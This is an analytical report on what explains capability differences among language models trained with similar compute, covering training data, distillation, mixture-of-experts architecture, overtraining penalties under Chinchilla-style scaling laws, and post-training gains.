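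The largest Cerebras-GPT model, with 13 billion parameters, used 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. It scores 51.3 per cent by total probability and 68.4 per cent after adjusting for length. If each Gopher model trained on 300 billion tokens, the Gopher family reaches the first score with about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifteenth of what Cerebras-GPT used, and the second with about 1.1 × 10²², or about half. The length-adjusted comparison scores both families in a similar way, and in it Gopher has no advantage over the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model.

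The remaining factor of two could come from data or method. DeepMind trained Gopher on MassiveText, its own collection of web pages, news, books and code, while Cerebras trained Cerebras-GPT on the Pile. The two families also differ in architecture, training settings and the ratio of tokens to parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, attributes the model's results to both scale and the dataset. Separating the effects of data and method requires training each family's recipe on the other's dataset, as the researchers did in September 2026.

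### Data among models of the same date

The factors of 11 and 12 come from comparing old data with new, but developers who train models in the same year rarely choose between the two. They can all download good public collections, and the better selection methods differ from one another by a factor of about 1.3 to 2.8.

Suppose differences in data alone would put a factor of three between the 10th and 90th percentiles of models from the same date. The full spread is about ten. If data is independent of the other causes, variances add on the logarithmic scale, and data accounts for

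(log 3 / log 10)² ≈ 0.23

or a little under a quarter of the variation. With a factor of five, the share would be about half.

The estimate of three may well be too low, because the public experiments mostly compare selections of the same web pages. They leave out licensed and expert-written data, and most of the synthetic text that companies produce for themselves. It seems reasonable to guess that training data accounts for a quarter to a half of the spread in general ability, but nobody has measured how much released models differ in their training data. For a single skill, the share could be much higher.

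### The teacher's compute

Some of the apparent benefit of training data comes from compute used on other models. When a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its recorded compute usually leaves out the compute used to train the larger model and generate those outputs.

DistilBERT, an early distilled model, shows how much it can matter whether the teacher's compute is counted. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with only 3 per cent of the training compute. If only DistilBERT's own training is counted, as is usual, its recipe looks more than 30 times as efficient as BERT's. But someone starting from scratch would have to train BERT first, bringing the total to 103 per cent of BERT's compute.

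Charging the whole teacher to one student can be unfair too, because many students may share it. A compromise is

total = student + generation + teacher / number of students

If ten student models shared BERT as their teacher, and generating BERT's outputs took little compute, each student's total would be 13 per cent, a saving of about eightfold.

Rewritten text creates the same problem on a larger scale. Nemotron-CC, one of the web collections Mizrahi and colleagues used, has 6.3 trillion tokens, including 1.9 trillion that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages. A model with 10 billion parameters would need about 3.8 × 10²² FLOP to write those rephrased tokens, assuming two operations per parameter per token and not counting the model's own training. That is nearly two thirds of the 5.9 × 10²² FLOP Mizrahi and colleagues used for each of their longest training runs.

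Developers seldom say how much of their training text comes from other models, so outsiders can't correct for this. Two models with the same recorded compute may differ partly because one of them learned from a teacher model trained with much more compute. This could also happen with frontier models. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled its reasoning model o3 from GPT-4.5.

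Whether to count the teacher's training compute depends on the question. It belongs in the total when the aim is to judge a training recipe, because otherwise the recipe gets credit for gains that came from the teacher's compute. But a developer who can download a strong model, or pay for its answers, doesn't have to train it again, so the student's compute is close to what that developer needs. A legal threshold that counts only the student's training run could miss a model that got much of its ability from a far larger one.

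## How much of the spread comes from architecture and training algorithms?

In the September 2026 experiment, six years of better model recipes (architecture, optimiser and training settings) cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, while better data cut it by a factor of 12. The 3.7 seems low, given that researchers replaced many parts of the transformer in that time.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to trace the gains to particular inventions, though it covers an earlier period. It tries to account for Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. A later revision changed some of the paper's numbers a lot, and the numbers below come from that revision unless marked otherwise.

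### One improvement at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative and retuning the learning rate each time. They measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Compute-equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise the signal before each block of a layer | Normalise it after | 1.87 |
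| AdamW optimiser | SGD, a simpler optimiser | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | under 1.05 |

If these gains were independent, they would multiply. To test this, the researchers built a "retro" transformer with four of the older choices at once. The modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one, well below the 3.55 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the older LSTM design, where multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times.

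When an old component replaces a newer one in a modern transformer, it may perform worse than it did in older models because the other parts don't suit it. This would make the newer component look more valuable than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare the problem to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7, not far below the predicted 3.55. For the whole step from LSTM to modern transformer, individual runs give 5.9, so the product is much too high by either method.

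*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar total for a larger model, with a combined gain of about 3.5 from three improvements to a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. One of them, FlashAttention, mainly makes the same operations run faster, so the number of operations may have fallen by less.

These results matter for the spread because companies describe their progress in multipliers. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that frontier companies regularly find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. A company with five improvements of 1.4 times each would be 5.4 times as efficient if the gains multiplied, but the actual gain could be half that.

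### Gains that grow with compute

The ablations explain very little of a 22,000-fold gain, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for improvements whose value increases with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a power law to each family:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the highest loss they compared, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute.

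The transformer's advantage grows with compute because the two power laws have different exponents. If an LSTM reaches some loss with compute C, setting the power laws equal shows that a transformer reaches the same loss with compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or C^0.72. The advantage is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's, so it is proportional to C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the advantage by about 1.9.

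Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) defines an improvement as scale-independent if its compute-equivalent factor is the same at every level of compute. One experiment at any size is then enough to measure it. If the factor changes with compute, the improvement is scale-dependent. Such an improvement might be worth 2 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000 times at 10²⁵, and researchers would have to test it at many sizes to find out.

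Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large run in 2023, and get a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, a better ratio of data to parameters for 3.7, and everything else for about 2.6.

The same problem affects any spread among recipes with different slopes. The modern and retro transformers differ only slightly, with exponents of 0.093 and 0.089, which the researchers treat as practically equal. Taken literally, though, this difference would raise the modern version's advantage from 1.33 in the tiny models to roughly 3 at 10²⁵ FLOP. A spread measured among small research models may therefore be narrower than the spread among the same recipes at the frontier.

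Measured efficiency gains also depend on which architecture is used as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each larger than the last but built by the same recipe. They assume that the mixture-of-experts design is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the series shows no improvement over time against that reference. When the reference is an LSTM, the same series seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year.

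This affects how quickly a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. Using an earlier version of the paper's results, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute grew with the frontier, but only about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the one-time switch to transformers.

### How far the tiny models can be trusted

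In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho finds the argument for scale-dependence plausible but not settled. The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the version of the paper that Ho discusses extrapolates from them to 10²³. Scale-dependence might itself change over that range. Ho also objects that the study took its estimate for data from other papers and left out post-training. And gains that depend on more compute can't easily explain why models have improved in the past year without much growth in training compute.

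The estimated total gain depends heavily on the exponents. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, if the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. An earlier version estimated the total at more than 20,000 times, although for a higher level of compute. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap.

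Another critic objected that the study tested only six changes, while the field had produced more than 40. The omissions included fine-grained mixture-of-experts models, which use many small experts, and Muon, a recent optimiser that the critic thought was worth about a factor of two by itself. One of the researchers replied that the paper was meant to explain Epoch AI's estimate, which ends in 2023, and agreed that several of the later methods were important.

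The reply is fair, but it limits what we can learn from the paper about models of the same date. No leading developer now chooses between an LSTM and a transformer, so the difference between them, which is the study's largest and least certain number, adds nothing to today's spread. Current developers are more likely to differ in their use of newer methods, of which mixture-of-experts is the best measured.

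### How a mixture-of-experts model works

An ordinary transformer is "dense", meaning that it uses all of its parameters for every token. Each layer has two main parts. Attention gives each token information from the tokens before it, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces most of its feed-forward networks with sets of smaller networks, called experts. Each set has a router, a small network that scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then combines those experts' outputs. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

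DeepSeek-V3 sends each token through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others, so only a small fraction of its parameters are active at a time (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

This is why only the active parameters count towards N in the compute formula. Scaling studies such as *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) do the equivalent by multiplying the number of tokens by the operations that the active parts perform on each one. Adding more experts while keeping the number of active ones fixed gives the model more room to store what it learns, at almost no extra cost in operations. (It does need more memory, which the formula ignores.)

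### What the design is worth

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group to measure how many times as much compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss as a given mixture-of-experts design. They found that this factor rises as the share of active experts falls and as compute grows. At 10²² FLOP, a design that activates about 3 per cent of its experts should be more than 7 times as efficient as a dense model.

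Their experiments went up to only 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so they tested the prediction with a larger pair of models, both trained on the same trillion tokens. One was a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, and the other was a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active. The mixture-of-experts model therefore used about a seventh of the compute (5 × 10²¹ FLOP compared with 3.7 × 10²²). The two models' final losses differed by about 0.01, and on a large set of benchmarks the mixture-of-experts model averaged 45.5 and the dense model 44.0.

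The two models differed much more on some individual tests than on average. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model led 48.0 to 35.7, while on one programming test it trailed 35.4 to 51.8. Still, the comparison is unusually good evidence about architecture because the same developer trained both models on the same data.

Other estimates range from 2 to 20. Gundlach and colleagues use a constant factor of 2, based on earlier comparisons. Tian and colleagues cite an early DeepSeek model that matched a dense 7-billion-parameter model with 2.8 billion active parameters, a factor of 2.5. Forethought points to a 2024 study of fine-grained experts that implies a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Tian and colleagues think that study's factors are higher partly because it used the same training settings for all its models, which can disadvantage some of them, and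 partly because its models activated a smaller share of their experts.

An older study concluded that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones disappears at large sizes. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the study training all its models on the same number of tokens. For the same compute, a mixture-of-experts model should have fewer active parameters than a dense one and train on more tokens, so fixing the number of tokens leaves it undertrained.

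Researchers have not settled whether the factor keeps growing with compute. Tian and colleagues' fitted formula implies that it rises by about a quarter for each tenfold increase in compute, which would make it about 12 at the scale of DeepSeek-V3. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments, finds that the best share of active parameters falls as models get larger, so developers who keep adjusting the design may gain more. But *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions in which extra experts mainly improve efficiency by a constant factor, without changing the scaling exponent.

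### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 that December. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta says it chose a standard dense transformer for Llama over a mixture of experts to keep training stable.

Meta trained all 405 billion of Llama's parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 trained on nearly as many tokens but has only 37 billion active parameters, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama used 11.5 times as much compute. Josephson's figures for chip-hours on similar chips, 30.84 million for Llama and 2.788 million for DeepSeek-V3, give a similar ratio of 11.

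DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, along with Alibaba's dense Qwen 2.5 72B, in its own test setup:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Mixture of experts | Dense | Dense |
| Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | 3.3 | 38 | 7.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (%) | 64.4 | 52.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH (%) | 61.6 | 49.0 | 54.4 |
| HumanEval (%) | 65.2 | 54.9 | 53.0 |
| Error in predicting the Pile (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.638 |

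DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama on all three benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. At the slope of 0.79, its lead on MMLU-Pro is equivalent to another factor of about 4 in compute, which makes DeepSeek's recipe nearly 50 times as efficient on that test.

The mixture-of-experts design can't explain all of DeepSeek's advantage over Llama, because Qwen, which is dense like Llama, also scored higher than Llama on MMLU-Pro and MATH with a fifth of the compute. By the same calculation, Qwen's recipe is about 9 times as efficient as Llama's on MMLU-Pro, and DeepSeek's is about 5 times as efficient as Qwen's.

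Much of the factor of 9 probably comes from data. Qwen was far worse than Llama at predicting the Pile, a broad mixture of text, but better at exam questions and mathematics, as one would expect if Alibaba had chosen its training text with such tasks in mind. DeepSeek also increased the share of mathematics and code in its data. But about 25 per cent of Llama's data was mathematics and reasoning and 17 per cent was code, so the quality of the text may have mattered more than the proportions.

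The Pile results give a second estimate that depends less on exam-like data. Llama's error was about 1 per cent lower than DeepSeek's. On the scaling curve from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, lowering error by that much at Llama's scale takes about 2.6 times the compute. DeepSeek's advantage in predicting text would then be 11.5/2.6, or a little over 4. This is only a rough check because the curve comes from much smaller dense models, but the estimate agrees well with the factor of 5 over Qwen.

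Architecture therefore explains at most a factor of about 4 or 5, out of nearly 50 on MMLU-Pro. That factor of 4 or 5 also includes the effects of other changes, such as a more compact form of attention and training the model to predict several tokens ahead, and of any remaining differences in data. General progress of 3 to 10 times a year would give a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 over five months, which overlaps with all of these effects.

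### Architecture among models of the same date

Developers copy successful designs quickly, which keeps differences in architecture and training algorithms small. Meta writes that Llama 3's architecture does not differ significantly from that of Llama and Llama 2, and that its gains came mainly from better data and larger scale. One of the few changes was a new tokeniser, which raised the amount of English text per token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. This gave a small improvement in efficiency, letting the model process about 24 per cent more text for the same compute.

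The mixture-of-experts design was a larger source of variation while only some developers used it. Suppose one model in ten uses it and is five times as efficient as the rest. On the logarithmic scale, the variance from this difference alone is

0.1 × 0.9 × (log₁₀ 5)² ≈ 0.044

If the 10th and 90th percentiles differ tenfold, the variance is about 0.15, and architecture would explain a little over a quarter of it. Its share would be larger if the two designs were equally common, and about a twentieth if the factor were 2 instead of 5.

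By 2025 most leading open models used a mixture-of-experts design, including all nine of the models with nearly equal compute compared earlier. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 both use it, yet they differed by a factor of about 18 on Epoch AI's index. The remaining differences in the design are mostly in the share of experts each model activates. Activating 3 per cent of the experts instead of 10 per cent improves efficiency by a factor of a little under 2, according to the formula from Tian and colleagues.

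If architecture and training algorithms make a factor of 2 difference between the 10th and 90th percentiles of current models, they account for about a tenth of the variation, by the same calculation as for training data. With a factor of 3, the share would be just under a quarter. A share in this range seems reasonable for recent open models, whose designs are public. The share is much harder to estimate for closed models, because a company that had found one of Amodei's rare tenfold improvements would have good reason not to publish it.

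## What does training small models for longer do to the comparison?

Two developers with the same data, architecture and compute can still end up with models of very different capability, depending on the model size they choose. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot.

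### The compute-optimal ratio

DeepMind trained over 400 models to find the best balance between model size and amount of training data for a given amount of compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) concludes that a developer who doubles the number of parameters should also double the number of training tokens. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and four times as much data. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, more than 7 points above Gopher.

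Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and this ratio became the usual rule of thumb for compute-optimal training. The factor of 3.7 that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to a better ratio of data to parameters comes from the switch to this rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined the Chinchilla result and confirmed it.

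The rule minimises the compute used to train a model and ignores the compute used to run it. Each token a model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so a model with a quarter of the parameters needs about a quarter as much compute to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) included this compute and found that developers who expect around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer. Researchers call this overtraining, although the model usually keeps improving.

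Today's open models are trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The figures below come from the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (a public table of open models) and two DeepSeek reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Year | Active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 27 | 14 | 520 |
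| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 32 | 36 | 1,100 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 | 36 | 60,000 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 2025 | 3.5 | 25 | 7,100 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 32 | 30.5 | 950 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 40 | 28.5 | 710 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 49 | 33 | 670 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 13 | 32 | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 16 | 45 | 2,800 |

The last six are mixture-of-experts models. They should train on more tokens per active parameter than a dense model, so comparing their ratios with 20 exaggerates how overtrained they are. If we counted all 1.6 trillion of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters, its ratio would be 21.

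### What overtraining costs

The Chinchilla study also fitted a formula for the loss L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that DeepMind's published constants fitted its own data badly, and they estimated new ones: E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

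Meta's Llama 3 8B is a good test case because it is dense and heavily overtrained. Meta trained its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives

L = 1.817 + 0.173 + 0.032 = 2.022

Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from the model's small size. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.037, while doubling the tokens, which takes the same compute, would lower it by only 0.007.

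To find the cheapest way to reach the same loss, we need the point where a 1 per cent increase in parameters helps exactly as much as a 1 per cent increase in tokens:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms still have to add up to the avoidable loss of 0.205, so the first must be 0.105 and the second 0.100. Solving each for its unknown gives

N = (482.01/0.105)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁰

D = (2085.43/0.100)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 6.4 × 10¹¹

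A model with 34 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens (19 tokens per parameter), would therefore have the same loss. Training it would take about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B used 5.5 times as much, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more.

The penalty is much smaller for Llama 3 70B, which Meta also trained on 15 trillion tokens. The two avoidable terms are 0.081 and 0.032, and the cheapest model with the same loss has 186 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. It would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with the 6.3 × 10²⁴ that Meta used, so the penalty is 1.7. The same calculation works for other dense models, with token counts from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* and the tracker:

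| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Least compute for the same loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 29 | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.3 × 10²³ | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 8.4 × 10²² | 4.5 × 10²² | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 60,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 81 |

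Using 5.5 times as much compute to train a smaller model can still reduce total compute if the model is used enough. Llama 3 8B took 5.9 × 10²³ more FLOP to train than the 34-billion-parameter model, but it uses about 5.2 × 10¹⁰ fewer FLOP for every token it processes. It would make up the difference after about 11 trillion tokens of use.

### How uncertain the penalty is

The penalty depends heavily on the constants. With DeepMind's original, unrounded constants, it falls from 5.5 to 2.5 for Llama 3 8B, because a shortage of data accounts for more of the loss under them.

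The newer constants are more credible. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the constants it produced implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the study's other two methods. But Besiroglu and colleagues had to work from 240 data points recovered from the colours in a published graph, so their values are uncertain too. The standard error of B, for example, is 1,293.

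The formula may also be wrong for heavily overtrained models. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. Quality kept improving, but formulas fitted only at ordinary token-to-parameter ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens helped. This suggests the real penalties at the bottom of the table could be even larger. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that, in most of its tests, predicted results for larger models and larger datasets better than the Chinchilla formula did.

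The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on data quality. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a DeepSeek study that found that fewer tokens per parameter were optimal when the text was better. The penalty of 5.5 is therefore a rough estimate for one model, based on a formula for models and data from 2022.

### Can developers predict overtrained models?

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web datasets, using 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. For each ratio of tokens to parameters, they plotted the avoidable loss against compute on logarithmic scales. The lines were nearly parallel, so overtraining seems to raise the loss at a given amount of compute without changing how quickly it falls as compute grows.

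If the two exponents in the loss formula are equal, parallel lines follow directly, and the penalty depends only on how far a model is from the best ratio. Let r be the model's ratio divided by the best one, and let η be half the common exponent, about 0.18. Then

penalty = [(r^η + r^(−η))/2]^(1/η)

Training at twice the best ratio of tokens to parameters takes only about 4 per cent more compute. Training at ten times the best ratio takes 1.6 times as much, and at a hundred times it takes 5.6 times as much. The small increase near the optimum fits the paper's finding that models at 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter were also roughly compute-optimal.

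Gadre and colleagues then used five small models, only one of them overtrained, to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. The larger model took 300 times as much compute as the five together, yet the prediction was within 0.7 per cent. But small errors in loss can correspond to large errors in compute. For a model like Llama 3 8B, a 0.7 per cent difference in loss is equivalent to a nearly 1.5-fold difference in compute.

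They could also predict average benchmark results, though this took more compute. For the same model, the predicted average error rate across 17 tasks was off by 3.6 per cent of the actual rate. Predictions for individual tasks were much worse. For a compute-optimal 6.9-billion-parameter model, the predicted error rate on HellaSwag was off by 26 to 82 per cent, depending on the training dataset.

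A developer can therefore estimate fairly well how much general ability it gives up by overtraining. But Gadre and colleagues did not test whether this holds after post-training, and their highest ratio was only about a third of Llama 3 8B's.

### Are overtrained models harder to fine-tune?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pre-training can make a model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned versions of Ai2's OLMo-1B saved at different points in its training to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for each version.

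Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving with more tokens. After fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 per cent worse on school science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token version did only as well as the one trained on 1.5 trillion, which is a further penalty of about a factor of two in training compute.

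The saved versions also differed in learning rate, because Ai2 had lowered it during the run. Springer and colleagues therefore trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the parameters, the models trained on more tokens lost more of their ability to predict text. Fine-tuning had a similar effect. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

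Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) dispute that the number of tokens is the main cause in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*. They studied SmolLM3-3B, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pre-training and lowered it only near the end. The amount the model forgot during fine-tuning jumped once the pre-training learning rate began to fall. They recommend fine-tuning with the lowest learning rate that works, and lowering the learning rate less, or for a shorter time, during pre-training.

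Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that they tested mostly models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The learning rate also doesn't fully explain the results for the small models that Springer and colleagues trained, since all of those ended with a learning rate of zero. Both the number of tokens and the learning rate may matter.

The problem seems too limited to make overtraining a mistake. Springer and colleagues did not see it in OLMo-7B, which they tested at up to 3 trillion tokens, or about 430 per parameter. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with fewer than a billion parameters and gave the smaller ones more attempts at each question, so that all used the same inference compute. On a set of science questions, the best overtrained model solved 66.8 per cent and the best compute-optimal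 model solved 57.6 per cent. Fine-tuning only slightly lowered the best ratio of training tokens to parameters.

### What overtraining does to the spread

Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B used nearly the same training compute, 8.4 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. If they had the same data and architecture, the formula would put Llama 2 70B ahead by a factor of about six. A direct comparison of their scores therefore understates how much Meta's data and methods improved between the two. With Llama 3 8B's compute, Meta could have trained a model ten times as large on a tenth of the tokens, and it would probably have been more capable.

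Better data and architecture can more than make up for overtraining. DeepSeek reports that the base version of V4.1-Flash is about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and coding. V4.1-Flash was trained on over four times as many tokens per active parameter, but it used less than half the compute by the usual formula.

Whether to correct for the overtraining penalty depends on the purpose of the comparison. To judge a developer's data and architecture, it makes sense to divide the model's compute by the penalty. To judge what the released model can do, no correction is needed. But someone who uses small, overtrained models to estimate what a given amount of compute can produce will underestimate it, because another developer could use the same compute to train a larger, more capable model.

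Overtraining explains part of the 18-fold gap between Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1. Scout was trained on about 2,400 tokens per active parameter, and DeepSeek-R1's base model on 400. If the best ratio for such models is between 20 and 120, Scout's overtraining penalty is two to three times as large as DeepSeek's. Other differences would then account for the remaining factor of six to nine.

If differences in overtraining typically separate the 10th and 90th percentiles of models with equal compute by a factor of two to three, they would account for a tenth to a quarter of the variation, by the same calculation as for data and architecture. The share is probably larger among small models, because their ratios of training tokens to parameters vary most.

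Overtraining also affects the conversion from capability to compute. Ho and colleagues took their slopes from the Llama families, but Meta trained the small and large Llama 3 models on about the same number of tokens, so the small ones are much more overtrained. Training compute rises 53-fold from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 405B. If every model were trained at the best ratio of tokens to parameters, the same improvement in loss would take a 270-fold increase. The Llama 3.1 slope is therefore too steep for comparing recipes with a fixed ratio, and a gap that it converts into a factor of 10 in compute would really be a factor of about 26. For Llama 2, the corrected factor would be about 18.

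## How much do post-training and thinking time add?

Developers settle a model's data, architecture and size before pre-training ends, then improve the model further with post-training. Until late 2024, post-training used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training in most language models, according to Epoch AI. But on some tests it helps as much as ten times more pre-training compute would.

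### What happens after pre-training

A newly pre-trained model can continue a piece of text, but it often fails to do what a user asks. In instruction tuning, developers train it further on examples of requests with good answers. They may then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a maths problem or programming task many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Reasoning models get much of their skill at long chains of reasoning this way.

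People can also improve a model without training it further. They can give it tools, such as a calculator or a web browser, or run it inside a scaffold, a program that splits a task into steps and calls the model for each one.

A model can also use more computation on each answer by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by writing many answers and submitting the most common one or the one that a second model (a verifier) rates highest.

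The formula 6 × N × D counts only pre-training compute unless D includes the tokens from later stages. A full count would include instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI says developers publish too little about post-training compute for outsiders to estimate how fast it has grown. Training totals never include tools, scaffolds or thinking time. Thinking time for a single question uses very little compute compared with training. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would use about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning, which is less than a billionth of the compute that trained DeepSeek-V3.

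### Estimates from 2023

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made the first broad attempt to express these gains in units of compute, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a model with some technique beat a larger model without it. If the larger model had taken 20 times as much compute to train, the technique was worth at least a 20-fold increase in training compute on that test.

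Toolformer was a model of about 7 billion parameters that its developers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. It showed no significant improvement in translation, although one of its tools was a translator.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent factor | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
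|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a verifier | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent scaffold | Over 10 on HumanEval | None | About 80 times |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned technical text | About 5 on science and engineering, over 67 on maths | 10% | Unchanged |
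| The same, submitting the most common of many answers | Over 6 on science and engineering, over 2,000 on maths | 10% | Over 16 or 64 times |
| InstructGPT's instruction tuning | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would. These figures are now out of date. Step-by-step prompting helped less when they tested it on newer models, and developers have since trained models to reason this way without a special prompt. They also couldn't say how much several techniques would add when combined.

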